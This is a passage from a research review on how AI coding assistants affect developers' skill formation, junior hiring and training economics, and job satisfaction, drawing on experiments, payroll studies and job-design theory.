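Neither problem has to show in a developer's work while she still has the tool. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, uses a simple notation to keep output and skill apart. Y is the immediate output, such as a finished feature. K0 is what a person can do unaided at the start of a period, and K1 is what they can do unaided at the end, including whether they remember it later and can apply it to new problems. The change in unassisted skill is then:

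ΔK = K1 − K0

AI can improve the work people produce while they learn no more than before, or even less. This seems to have happened among mathematics learners after ChatGPT's release. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that, on problems AI could easily solve, the odds of a correct answer in later unsupervised tests rose by 85%, while results in supervised tests got worse. A teacher who saw only the unsupervised tests would have thought that students were learning more.

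A smaller ΔK isn't always a loss. Suppose the clinic's software firm tests two developers on database queries, without AI, in January and again in July:

| Developer | January (K0) | July, after using AI (K1) | ΔK | July, if they had not used AI | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 80 | 70 | −10 | 80 | −10 |
| Newcomer | 20 | 35 | +15 | 50 | −15 |

The experienced developer has lost skill. The newcomer has improved, so his manager may see nothing wrong, but he would have improved more without AI, and that shortfall is larger than his colleague's loss.

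Nobody can observe how the same person would have done without AI, so researchers compare people who use it with people who don't. If they assign people at random, the two groups should start with about the same average skill, and one test at the end is enough to estimate AI's effect on how much their skills change.

### Learning a new library

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports the best-known experiment of this kind on developers. Shen and Tamkin studied how 52 people learned Trio, a library (a collection of ready-made code) for Python programs that do several things at once. All of them used Python at least once a week, and none had used Trio. Anthropic, where Shen and Tamkin did the research, describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years and only four for three years or less.

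Participants had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. They wrote a timer that printed each passing second while other functions ran, and a function that fetched records and handled missing ones. Everyone had written instructions and web search. Half also had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could see their code and write a complete, correct solution if they asked. Everyone knew a quiz would follow, but they were told to finish as fast as possible.

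The quiz had 14 questions worth 27 points in total, and participants weren't allowed to use AI. It covered debugging, reading code and the concepts behind Trio. Shen and Tamkin left out questions that required writing code, because a web search or an AI tool can easily fix small syntax errors.

The AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%. The widely quoted figure of "17% lower" refers to percentage points; the AI group's score was about a quarter lower than the other group's. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points. If AI made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance in only about one in a hundred such experiments.

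The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could be due to chance. Some people spent up to 11 minutes in total composing questions, which used up the time the assistant could have saved them. Still, everyone with AI finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time.

The gap was widest on the debugging questions and narrowest on reading code. People without AI had run into more errors during the task, typically three compared with one, and more of their errors came from misunderstanding Trio. Shen and Tamkin think that fixing those errors taught them the concepts. This explanation is plausible, but they hadn't planned to compare types of question, so that comparison is weaker evidence than the overall score.

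The trial doesn't prove that AI makes people slower or dumber, though Goedecke complains in *How does AI impact skill formation?* that people treat it as proof of both. The AI group was, if anything, slightly faster, and its members learned less about one library, Trio, without losing anything they already knew. They took the quiz minutes after the task. They were also paid the same however well they did and had no further use for Trio, so they had less reason to pay attention than a developer who will have to maintain Trio code for two years.

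Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents to do more harm than the chat assistant, because agents require even less of the developer. That is a reasonable guess, but the trial didn't test it. Commercial bias is unlikely to explain the result, since Anthropic sells coding agents.

### Six ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the participants' screens and sorted almost everyone in the AI group into six patterns:

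| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
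| Repeatedly had it find errors or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

The twelve people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, slightly more than people who had no AI. The twelve in the bottom three rows averaged about 33%. These averages don't prove that AI does no harm as long as people ask it to explain things.

The table can't show that, because people chose how to use the assistant. Someone who already half understood this kind of programming could ask good conceptual questions, and would probably have done well on the quiz anyway. Someone who was lost would keep asking the assistant what was wrong, so being lost could explain both the 31 minutes and the 24%. Comparing the more successful half of the AI group with everyone in the other group is also unfair, because the other group must have had a more successful half too. Each pattern includes two to seven people, and Anthropic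 acknowledges that the analysis doesn't establish cause.

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave some people a GPT-5 assistant for eleven fraction problems, then removed it without warning for the last three. The 308 people who had used the assistant solved 71% of the last three problems, compared with 77% for the 277 who had worked without it. Among the assistant users, those who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65%, and those who said they had asked for hints solved 76%.

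This looks like the pattern in the Trio trial. But the 37 people who said they had ignored the assistant solved 89%, 12 points more than the people who never had one, even though both groups had practised without help. They were presumably better at fractions or more determined, although a short test at the start had found no significant difference between the groups. If ability or determination can produce a 12-point gap, it could also produce much of the gap between people who asked for hints and people who asked for answers.

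### Students who remembered less and students who learned more

A retention experiment from September 2026 found a similar drawback among beginners. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, Bergh and Vassar (2026) gave computer science students three short C programming tasks. The analysis covers 55 students, 29 who could use ChatGPT and 26 who had Google with its AI features switched off. Afterwards, the students answered ten questions from memory about the tasks and the programming ideas behind them, and they answered the same questions again 48 hours later.

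| Result | With ChatGPT | With Google |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the programming tasks | 89% | 69% |
| Recall straight afterwards | 41% | 53% |
| Recall after 48 hours | 39% | 52% |
| Accurately recalled a line of their own code straight afterwards | 48% | 85% |
| Average time on the tasks | 16.4 minutes | 24.1 minutes |

The students with ChatGPT did better work but remembered less of it. They didn't forget faster over the two days, so the difference in memory arose while they were doing the tasks.

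Students with ChatGPT remembered about a quarter less, but they also spent about a third less time on the tasks, which may explain much of the difference. Bergh and Vassar acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of thinking less hard from that of spending less time with the material. The experiment is also better evidence about memory than about programming skill, because remembering a line of code is different from being able to write a new one.

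*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found the opposite effect, a gain in learning, in an experiment where both groups spent about the same time. The 211 participants, undergraduates at Middlebury College, had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. On a test taken afterwards without AI, students who had been allowed to use it for the essay scored 63.5%, compared with 56.3% for those who had not. The gain was 0.28 standard deviations, a measure of the gap relative to the spread of scores. The Trio trial found a loss of 0.74 standard deviations.

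A week later, the students who had been allowed AI were still 3.9 points ahead (0.21 standard deviations). If AI made no difference, there would be about a 7% chance of seeing a gap that large. Some of the first gain may have come from cheating, since students in the AI group were more likely to admit breaking the rules on the first test. Without the students who admitted it, that gain falls to 0.15 standard deviations. The second test is more convincing because nobody broke the rules, although its result is less certain.

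Time can't fully explain these differences, because people with AI in the Trio trial spent almost as long on the task as people without it and still learned much less. The effect may depend on whether the assistant replaces the part of the work that teaches the skill. The students writing essays needed to understand a topic, and an assistant could help by explaining gene editing. They used it most often for explanations and shifted some of their time from writing to reading. People learning Trio needed to work out how its parts behaved, and a solution from the assistant let them skip that step.

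A few students in the essay experiment had AI write for them. Their first essays were rated far above those of students without AI, but the advantage had disappeared a week later, when they wrote without help. Because they chose to work that way, the results may reflect differences between the students as well as the effect of AI, as with the six patterns in the Trio trial.

### Years of practice among competitive programmers

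These experiments lasted about an hour. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces from 2018 to 2025. Codeforces is a website where people practise programming puzzles and enter rated contests.

Codeforces doesn't record who uses AI, so Yao inferred it from how people practised. Someone who pastes in an AI tool's solutions should solve more puzzles at the first attempt, need fewer attempts per puzzle and make fewer quick corrections, so Yao combined these signs into one score. After ChatGPT's release, ordinary users with a score one standard deviation higher still improved, but they gained about 18 fewer rating points, a difference equal to about 6% of the average gain.

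Among finalists in two international contests that ban AI, by contrast, the practice score had no clear relation to ratings. Among finalists in the university contest who had started competing after Copilot's release, those who moved further toward AI-like practice tended to be in teams that solved more problems. That result comes from only 67 people and could be due to chance (p = 0.055).

Yao suggests that AI can either replace practice or improve it, and that qualifying rounds without AI keep out people who have let it replace practice. The rounds might also lead people to practise properly because they expect to compete without AI. Yao's data can't distinguish between these explanations.

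The inferred AI use is uncertain because the change in practice didn't begin abruptly when ChatGPT came out, and it was largest on fairly difficult puzzles and absent on the easiest ones, where AI should have helped most. But the link between inferred AI use and slower progress was near zero among ordinary users who had started competing by 2018 and strongest among those who had started after Copilot's release, as one would expect if AI were partly responsible. I would treat the study as a sign that the findings of the short experiments may hold over the long run, but not as a measure of how much AI slows people's progress.

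### What separates harmful from harmless use

The best explanation for the mixed results is that AI harms learning when it does the thinking a person needs to practise, and does little harm, or helps, when it supports that thinking. To test this properly, researchers would have to control how people use AI instead of letting them choose. Fan points out that researchers can assign a tool at random but can't directly assign how hard people think. For example, someone can use a hints-only tool without thinking hard, or carefully check a complete answer line by line.

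Assigning people different tools gives much better evidence than comparing people who chose different habits. Fan describes a trial in which Bastani and colleagues assigned different AI assistants to about a thousand secondary school students learning mathematics. Students with an ordinary GPT-4 assistant did 48% better in practice but 17% worse in a later exam without it. Students whose assistant gave hints did 127% better in practice, with no detectable loss in the exam. Both assistants used the same underlying model. Because the students didn't choose their version, differences in ability or motivation can't easily explain the result.

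Contractor and Reyes list six experiments in which researchers steered people toward using the same AI tool in ways meant to help them learn. This steering raised later test scores in four of the experiments, by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. In one of the other two, written advice persuaded students to paste fewer questions into the tool but didn't improve their exam results. Good advice may therefore be less effective than a tool that withholds the answer.

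Making help more expensive might work too. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles with AI help that was cheap, expensive or unavailable. Those with cheap help asked for more of it and improved least. They gained 1.32 points on the experiment's measure, compared with 1.66 when help was expensive and 1.95 when there was none. The differences follow the expected order, but the evidence for them is weak.

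How much a developer's skills suffer when she hands a task to an agent can depend on what she still needs to learn. She loses little by having it write a database query if she has already written fifty. But if she has never understood how a booking system stops two patients from taking the same slot, she misses a chance to learn by having the agent write that part. She could try it herself first and then ask the agent what she got wrong.

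This takes longer, and deadlines discourage it. In the Trio trial, the people who had AI write everything were the fastest. Asking for hints can also fail. One of Bergh and Vassar's students asked ChatGPT for questions and hints instead of solutions, and the conversation kept repeating itself without progress until time ran out.

*Agents That Teach* (Mehra, Suri and colleagues, 2026) proposes teaching developers after the agent has done the work. The prototype watches a coding agent, picks out ideas the developer may not know, and leaves a short question for her to answer when she has time. If she can't explain why the agent made a change, she gets a brief lesson on it. Mehra and colleagues haven't yet tested whether anyone learns from this. A developer with a deadline could ignore the questions, but the approach doesn't slow the agent down.

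### The skills needed to check AI's work

In Anthropic's 2025 study, some of the company's staff worried that if Claude writes nearly everything, they may lose the coding skills they need to check its work. Bainbridge made the same argument about control rooms. Losing the ability to check code matters more than losing the ability to write it by hand. A developer can look up syntax she has forgotten, but she won't know to look anything up if she can no longer tell that a change exposes patients' records.

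The Trio trial supports part of this worry. The AI group trailed the other group most on debugging, a skill developers need to catch an agent's mistakes. So a developer who uses an agent to work with an unfamiliar library may struggle to check the result. If firms also hire fewer junior developers, fewer people will be learning how to check an agent's work.

But the trial doesn't show that experienced developers lose what they already know. To show that, researchers would have to test developers without AI, have some use agents for several months while others work without them, and then test everyone again without AI. None of these studies did this. Of the several studies Contractor and Reyes list on how people perform without AI after working with it, only the Trio trial is about developers.

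The result of such a test is hard to predict. Reviewing an agent's code gives developers practice in reading code, so that skill might last while their ability to write code from scratch fades. Developers who investigate the agent's mistakes also practise debugging, so they might keep that skill, while those who paste each error message back into the agent might lose it.

Developers' own impressions are an imperfect substitute. Most of the junior developers interviewed for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) said that learning through AI was shallower than learning by reading and by trial and error. They may be right, though people tend to value whatever they found difficult. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, students who had been allowed AI estimated its effect on their later test scores fairly accurately on average (3.0 points, compared with a measured 3.9). Students who had not been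 allowed AI expected it to help them by 25.5 points. People may therefore have some idea of what AI does to their learning once they have used it, at least over a week. The experiment does not show whether they would notice a skill declining over two years.

### Doctors, lawyers and support staff

Researchers have tested some other professionals without AI after longer periods of use, with mixed results. Yao cites a study of doctors who perform colonoscopies. After their clinics introduced AI that helps to spot growths, the doctors found growths in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI, down from 28.4% before. This is the most direct sign that experienced professionals can lose a skill by relying on AI. But Liu and colleagues class the evidence as correlational, so something else may have changed at the same time, such as which patients the doctors examined without AI.

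Patent lawyers did better. Yao reports that Autor and colleagues ran a three-month experiment with an AI drafting tool and then gave the lawyers a task without it. Senior lawyers who had used AI outperformed those who hadn't. Junior lawyers showed no average gain, but those who had used AI were more likely to do either well or poorly, perhaps because some learned from it and others relied on it to do the work. Yao also cites a call centre where staff who had used an AI assistant handled chats faster during its outages than before they got it, though their added experience may explain some of the improvement.

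These studies are only analogies for software development. A doctor searching for growths does much the same visual task many times a week and may have one chance to notice each growth, whereas a developer does many different tasks and can usually take a second look. The tools used by the lawyers and the call centre helped people with work they still largely did themselves, so those tools are closer to autocomplete than to an agent that works alone for an hour. The studies do show that losing skill is possible but not inevitable.

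Mehra and colleagues note that people in aviation and medicine have proposed simulator training and a minimum amount of unaided practice. A software firm could do something similar with little effort by having developers occasionally fix a fault without AI, which would also show whether they still can.

### Skills that may no longer matter

Developers have given up skills before without much regret. Early programmers wrote the low-level instructions that compilers now produce. Most developers today couldn't do this by hand, and few employers would pay them to learn. If AI agents take over writing code in today's programming languages, falling scores on a coding test would show the loss of a skill that the job no longer requires. Shen and Tamkin accept part of this argument, since they expect remembering syntax to matter less and designing systems to matter more.

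Losing a skill can also be worthwhile. The developer at the clinic's software firm has clearly lost skill, since he needs an afternoon to write a query when the AI service goes down. But if that happens twice a year, he loses about a day, and the agent may save him more than that in a month.

The comparison with compilers is imperfect because a compiler follows fixed rules, while an agent has to guess what an ambiguous request means. Developers hardly ever have to check a compiler's output, but as long as they have to check an agent's guesses, they need to understand the code it writes. Better agents will make fewer mistakes, but they can't remove the ambiguity from a request that the clinic's staff haven't thought through. Knowing what to ask the clinic is therefore likely to stay valuable for longer than knowing how to write the query.

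Developers who lose depth may gain breadth. Some of the Microsoft developers surveyed by Choudhuri and colleagues could now build user interfaces as well as write back-end code, and open-source maintainers with free access to Copilot encountered more programming languages. However, this is mostly evidence of what developers can do with AI (Y in Fan's notation). Back-end developers who can build an interface only with an agent can do more for their employers, but they may know no more about interfaces than before. They have gained a skill themselves if they can explain why the agent built the page as it did, or repair it when the agent can't.

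## Entry-level work and the training of new developers

Most developers who check an agent's code today learned to judge code by writing simple programs in their first jobs. Firms needed those programs and could hire recent graduates cheaply to write them. If agents now write them instead, firms have less reason to hire beginners, who then get fewer chances to practise.

### How simple tasks paid for training

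Suppose the clinic's software firm hires a graduate. In his first year he adds boxes to forms, writes small tests and corrects error messages. The firm gets useful code at a low wage, and he learns where the system keeps patients' records, which changes tend to break the reminder service, and what his colleagues object to in code review. Once an agent can add the boxes for a few dollars, the firm would be hiring him mainly for the work he could do in three years, and he may have moved to another employer by then.

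The economist Gary Becker observed that firms have little reason to teach skills that are useful everywhere, because a competitor can then hire the trained worker. Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* explains that employers got round this by having juniors earn money for the firm while they learned. For instance, a law firm can bill clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year lawyer's contract reviews.

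*Training in the Age of AI* (Garicano and Rayo, 2025) models the bargain between junior workers and the firm that trains them. Juniors accept less pay than their work is worth, and the firm makes up the difference by teaching them. It teaches them gradually because it can't stop them from leaving for a better-paid job once they are trained.

Whether this training bargain survives AI depends on what Garicano and Rayo call the expertise leverage ratio. The later version of *Training in the Age of AI* defines this as the output of a fully trained person divided by the output of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If the ratio is above the mathematical constant e (about 2.72), training is at least as profitable as it was before AI. If it is below e, training gets shorter, and further advances in AI could end it.

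A simplified version shows where e comes from. Suppose the junior earns nothing during T years of training and afterwards earns the full value of what he produces, x a year. Both he and the firm discount future income at a rate of r a year. He stays only if finishing is worth at least as much as leaving now, so after t years the firm can't have taught him to produce more than:

x × e^(−r(T − t))

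The firm keeps this output while he trains, and its value to the firm at the start is:

x × T × e^(−rT)

This is largest when training lasts 1/r years, and the junior then starts at x/e, or about 37% of an expert's output. If AI can do less than that, it doesn't affect the bargain. If AI can do more, the firm has to bring him up to AI's level before his work is worth anything, and it has less left to teach in exchange for his labour. With a discount rate of 20%, the results are:

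| Expert's output ÷ output of a novice who just outperforms AI | Length of training | Firm's gain, in years of an expert's output |
|---|---|---|
| 2.72 or more | 5 years | 1.8 |
| 2 | 3.5 years | 1.7 |
| 1.5 | 2 years | 1.4 |
| 1.1 | 6 months | 0.4 |

The firm's gain hardly changes at first and then falls quickly. If the firm also loses a year of an expert's output supervising each junior, training stops being worthwhile when the ratio drops to about 1.3.

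In the model, this doesn't have to happen, because AI can also make experts more productive. In Kellogg Insight's *Sparring with AI*, Rayo says the question is whether "the floor or the ceiling" is rising faster. In software, agents are raising both. They do more of the work beginners used to do, and senior developers who direct them well can produce more than before.

A firm that stops training new developers saves money now but may leave the profession short of experts later. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* describes this problem in a 2025 model of economic growth. In the model, a novice who works beside an expert picks up tacit knowledge, which is hard to write down, and reaches the expert's level in the next period. If AI lets experts work without novices, they produce more at first, but fewer people can later replace them. An individual firm has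 little reason to prevent this, since much of the loss falls on other employers years later.

### Fewer young developers on the payroll

The best-known evidence on entry-level jobs comes from ADP, a payroll company. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time US workers each month from January 2021 to June 2026, at firms that used ADP throughout. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work language models could do or speed up. Software developers are in the most exposed group.

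From November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others. This gap had been 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

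ADP Research reports that employment of developers in the youngest age group was 20% lower in July 2025 than at its peak in late 2022. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's dashboard, updated in October 2026, still shows large declines for developers aged 22 to 25, modest declines for the next-youngest groups and growth among older developers.

In the exposed occupations, the gap opened because firms hired fewer young people, not because young workers became more likely to leave or lose their jobs. The people missing out on practice are therefore mainly those who never entered the profession. If nobody joined later, a fifth fewer developers in their early twenties would mean roughly a fifth fewer with ten years' experience in the mid-2030s. But people can start later, and firms may need fewer experts by then.

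### Interest rates, over-hiring and other explanations

US interest rates began to rise in March 2022, shortly before the decline, and technology firms had hired heavily during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several such explanations by comparing young workers in the most and least exposed groups of occupations, then allowing for other differences between those occupations:

| What the comparison allows for | Gap in employment growth, ages 22 to 25 |
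|---|---|
| Nothing else | −17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points |
| Remote work | −15.2 points |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 points |
| All three | −8.0 points |

Interest rates make almost no difference to the gap, which kept widening long after rates peaked. But the measure of sensitivity to rates comes from data before 2020 and mainly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss how higher rates affected software firms.

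Allowing for education makes much more difference. It halves the gap, and chance could plausibly explain what remains. Brynjolfsson and colleagues offer two possible explanations. AI may be best at the textbook knowledge that graduates bring to a first job, in which case education is part of how AI affects them. Or something else, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, may have hurt young people in graduate occupations.

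Over-hiring explains some of the decline. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of the fall reversed that rise, and the other 17 took relative employment below its pre-pandemic level.

The gap is also about the same size when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out computer occupations. This result is good evidence that a slump in technology didn't cause the pattern elsewhere, but it can't explain what happened to developers, because it excludes them. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues say young developers' employment fell for several reasons. They also found that, after allowing for changes that affected each firm as a whole, the decline in exposed occupations became clear only in 2024. This timing fits AI better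 than a fall starting in 2022 would, since early tools could do much less of a junior's work. However, the estimates behind this timing became more sensitive to the choice of method in the August revision.

A surge in computing graduates could also make jobs harder to find. In *As the coding boom fades, computer science grads focus on AI skills*, Hollingsworth and Forster (2026) report unemployment of about 7.1% among recent computing graduates and attribute it partly to high enrollment during the boom. But more competition among graduates wouldn't by itself reduce the number of young developers in jobs.

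### Junior jobs at firms that adopt AI

The payroll records don't show which firms use AI. In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) searched almost 200 million US job advertisements for jobs that involved bringing generative AI into a firm's work. By March 2025, 10,433 of about 281,000 firms had advertised at least one such job. They then used LinkedIn profiles to count the junior and senior workers at each firm.

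Junior employment at firms that adopted generative AI followed the same trend as at other firms until the end of 2022. Within six quarters, it then fell by about 9% relative to the other firms, mostly because adopting firms hired fewer juniors. Senior employment stayed on its earlier trend. Juniors already at adopting firms became less likely to leave, and slightly more of them were promoted.

Hosseini and Lichtinger also tested whether interest rates or the technology slump could explain the result. They compared juniors with seniors at the same firm in the same quarter, which rules out any shock that affected both groups equally. The result held after they allowed for trends in junior hiring within each industry, and junior employment at adopting firms had not responded more than at other firms to past unexpected changes in interest rates. Firms that adopt AI may still differ in ways these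 tests miss, and the study covers all occupations, not only developers.

The decline began surprisingly soon after ChatGPT's release. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest, but couldn't test, that firms cut hiring because of what they expected AI to do. They note that the decline may be temporary if firms expected too much. Agents have improved so much since then that firms now seem less likely to resume hiring juniors out of disappointment with AI.

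The content of junior jobs also changed. Hosseini and Lichtinger analysed the tasks in about 355,000 job advertisements from 1,000 firms. After ChatGPT's release, tasks that AI could help with became rarer in junior advertisements at firms that adopted AI, compared with other firms, but not in senior advertisements. There was little sign that tasks once reserved for seniors had moved into junior jobs. The evidence that juniors' AI-assisted tasks became rarer is only moderately strong, but the findings suggest that firms may have removed simple tasks that gave juniors practice without replacing them with harder work.

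### How juniors can gain more and still get fewer jobs

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, by Cui and colleagues, reports three field experiments with software developers. Less experienced developers were more likely to adopt an autocomplete tool, and their productivity rose more. This seems to make juniors better value for employers.

An experiment like this measures how much a tool helps people who already have jobs and tasks, not how many of them the firm would hire if it could plan the work afresh. Hosseini and Lichtinger use a model to explain how juniors' productivity and hiring can move in opposite directions. In the model, AI takes over some junior tasks completely, makes juniors faster at the rest, and lets them take on some of the seniors' tasks.

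Suppose the clinic's software firm employs ten juniors for 40 hours a week each, and the amount of software it can sell stays the same. An agent takes over the simple forms and tests. AI also makes juniors 50% more productive at everything else, so seniors hand some of their work down:

| Junior work | Hours a week before AI | Hours a week with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Simple forms and tests | 160 | 0 |
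| Larger parts of features | 240 | 160 |
| Work handed down by seniors | 0 | 40 |
| Total | 400 | 200 |

The firm now needs five juniors instead of ten, though each is more productive and does harder work. Those five may learn faster than juniors used to, but the other five get no training. The average experience of its developers also rises, simply because the firm employs fewer beginners.

The result depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If it is 1 or lower, the firm needs roughly the same mix of work as before and uses the extra productivity to employ fewer people. If it is well above 1, the firm may shift toward work that juniors now do at lower cost. The firm could also keep all ten juniors if lower prices brought in enough new customers, but the model leaves out this possibility.

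Junior developers probably lose more tasks to agents, relative to the speed they gain, than they do to autocomplete. Autocomplete mostly makes a junior faster, while an agent lets a senior complete a whole task without involving a junior.

Firms may also be less able to recognise a promising beginner. Seldo (2026) argues in *A proposal* that firms used to choose juniors through coding interviews and don't yet know how to test for the new job. Ye similarly argues that competent code is now weaker evidence about the person who submitted it. Seldo also reports that juniors' share of the engineers Anthropic hires has fallen from 27% to 9% since 2025. The fall could partly reflect more senior hiring, and few companies rely as heavily on coding agents as Anthropic does.

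### How juniors become seniors

In *Who Will Become the Next Senior?*, Yu and Moon (2026) examine how generative AI affects new developers' learning. In March 2026 they interviewed 14 people in South Korea, including six developers with at least six years' experience and eight computing students or recent graduates who hadn't yet started work.

Most of the senior developers said they now used AI for tasks they would once have given to juniors. One startup founder let many junior engineers go in the second half of 2025 and noticed no effect on productivity. "What can a junior engineer do better than a 100,000-won Claude subscription?" he asked. He had learned the trade through such work, writing code to order and debugging it every day as a part-time developer. He called the shortage of future seniors a serious problem that nobody knew how to solve. The problem is hard for individual firms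 to fix because his decision made sense for his company that year.

A developer at a large company disagreed, saying that juniors there did and learned much the same things as before, but with help from AI. Yu and Moon suggest that formal training may protect junior work at large companies, though they base this on only one case.

Several people described a senior developer's skill as knowing what not to do. One student reported having seen only good examples and not knowing what bad ones looked like. Another got the same grade in two similar courses but felt he had learned much more in the one where ChatGPT couldn't do the assignments. These accounts fit the Trio trial, in which people who used AI learned less.

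Yu and Moon found their interviewees through personal and professional contacts, and the study can't show how common these experiences are. Its "juniors" were not yet working, so it is better evidence of how seniors hand out tasks and how students learn than of what happens to a junior in a first job.

Juniors who do find work may learn less from their colleagues if they take their questions to an AI tool. If the graduate at the clinic's software firm wants to change the time limit for moving an appointment, an agent can tell him which line to edit. A colleague might also explain why the clinic chose that limit and notice that he has misunderstood how rebooking works. There is little direct evidence that junior employees ask colleagues less. The closest evidence is Hoffmann and colleagues' finding that open-source maintainers with free Copilot worked with fewer people, perhaps because they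 asked the tool instead. But those maintainers run popular projects and have less to learn from colleagues than a new graduate does.

Hollingsworth and Forster report that a growing share of the employers hiring computing graduates are smaller businesses that want help with AI. One graduate sent out hundreds of applications before a civil engineering firm hired him to promote AI there. A job like that can bring responsibility early, but a small business may have no senior developer to answer a new developer's questions or review their code.

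Firms can still set aside simple work for beginners. One developer Yu and Moon interviewed said her team starts newcomers on tasks as small as adding a missing full stop. The newcomer makes the correction, opens a pull request, goes through code review and releases the change to users. The team then assigns larger tasks without explaining how to solve them, and eventually asks the newcomer to find a problem and fix it. An agent could add the full stop in seconds, so the newcomer's work no longer covers the cost of this practice. The team has to pay for it, and a competitor can still hire the newcomer once she is trained.

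## Job satisfaction and the enjoyment of programming

Many people became developers because they liked programming. When an agent writes most of the code, they may be glad to lose the dull parts, or they may miss the part they enjoyed most. Researchers have found evidence for both reactions, partly because they have asked about different things, such as whether developers like the tool, concentrate well or are happy at work. Psychologists had already worked out what tends to make a job satisfying, and their work helps explain how AI could make developers more or less satisfied.

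### Five characteristics of a motivating job

In the 1970s Richard Hackman and Greg Oldham identified five characteristics that make a job motivating, and researchers still use their questionnaire to measure them. *The New Social Image* (2026), a study of how people see themselves and their colleagues when they use AI at work, applies the questionnaire to jobs done with AI.

*Skill variety* is the range of skills a job uses. With an agent, a back-end developer at the clinic's software firm can build the booking page as well as the database behind it. But if every task consists of writing a request and reading the result, her day may feel less varied even though she works on more parts of the system.

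*Task identity* means completing a whole, recognisable piece of work. She can now take the waiting list from the clinic's first request to its release without waiting for a specialist. But if the agent does everything between the request and the final check, she may not feel she made it.

*Task significance* is the job's effect on other people. AI probably changes this least, because patients benefit from being able to move an appointment whether a developer or an AI wrote the code. The developer's work might matter more to them if she has time to fix small faults that annoy them every day.

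*Autonomy* is control over one's own work. *Artificial Intelligence and Job Design* (2026) divides it into choosing when to work, making decisions about the work and choosing methods, and considers decision-making particularly important for motivation and satisfaction. An AI agent gives a developer more freedom over her time because it can keep working while she is in a meeting, but it tends to choose the method unless she specifies one. Whether she makes the important decisions depends mostly on her employer.

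*Feedback* is information about how well the worker is doing. An agent can run tests within seconds, so a developer finds out sooner whether a change works. But a passed test measures the agent's work more than her own, and she may hear less from colleagues if she stops asking them for help.

Hackman and Oldham combined the five ratings, each from 1 to 7, into a single score:

Motivating potential = (variety + identity + significance) ÷ 3 × autonomy × feedback

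Here are some invented ratings for one developer's job before AI and for two jobs at the clinic's software firm afterwards:

| Job | Variety | Identity | Significance | Autonomy | Feedback | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the code by hand | 5 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 100 |
| Directing several agents | 5 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 150 |
| Comparing changes with a checklist | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 24 |

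The same tools could therefore make one job more motivating and another much less so. Because the formula multiplies by autonomy, the firm would help the woman with the checklist more by letting her make decisions than by giving her more varied work. Restoring her autonomy to 5 would raise her score to 60, while restoring variety and identity to their old levels would raise it only to 40.

The formula doesn't include how much a person likes a particular activity. The man who directs the agents scores highest in the table, but he may have been happier writing the code.

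### Autonomy, competence and connection

Self-determination theory, developed by the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, starts from people's needs rather than the features of a job. It holds that people are more motivated and feel better when they act by their own choice, feel capable and feel connected to others. Autonomy appears in both theories, but competence and connection are not among the five characteristics.

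AI can help developers produce more while making them feel less capable. For *Developer Productivity in the Age of Generative AI*, Appiah (2026) interviewed 12 senior engineers between May and August 2025 and concluded that AI strengthened their autonomy but threatened their sense of competence, because they worried about losing skills. A developer who uses an agent to finish an unfamiliar feature may be proud of it or may suspect that anyone could have done it.

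Developers need connection with colleagues, though outsiders think of the job as solitary. Some of Anthropic's staff missed being asked for help, and one found it "sad" to need colleagues less. In *At What Cost?*, Guizani, Subasinghage and colleagues (2026) warn that AI could make development "faster, but lonelier". Their position paper has no new data, but a survey by Houck and colleagues provides some evidence for the concern. Only 48% of developers who had adopted AI agreed that it had improved their ability to collaborate.

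People's needs also differ. Schmitt, Gajos and Mokryn (2024) studied engineers at a medium-sized US software organisation where using generative AI was optional, and found that their reactions to it varied.

### Programmers' ratings of work with and without AI

Some of these changes show up when programmers compare the two ways of working. Mali, Leinonen and Edwards (2026), in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience*, asked 48 people, 33 of them software engineers, how far they agreed with 26 statements about programming with AI and about programming without it. They ran the survey from June to September 2026, after agents had become common. These are some of the average ratings, where 1 means strong disagreement and 5 strong agreement:

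| Experience | Without AI | With AI | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Having control over the design | 4.54 | 3.38 | Yes |
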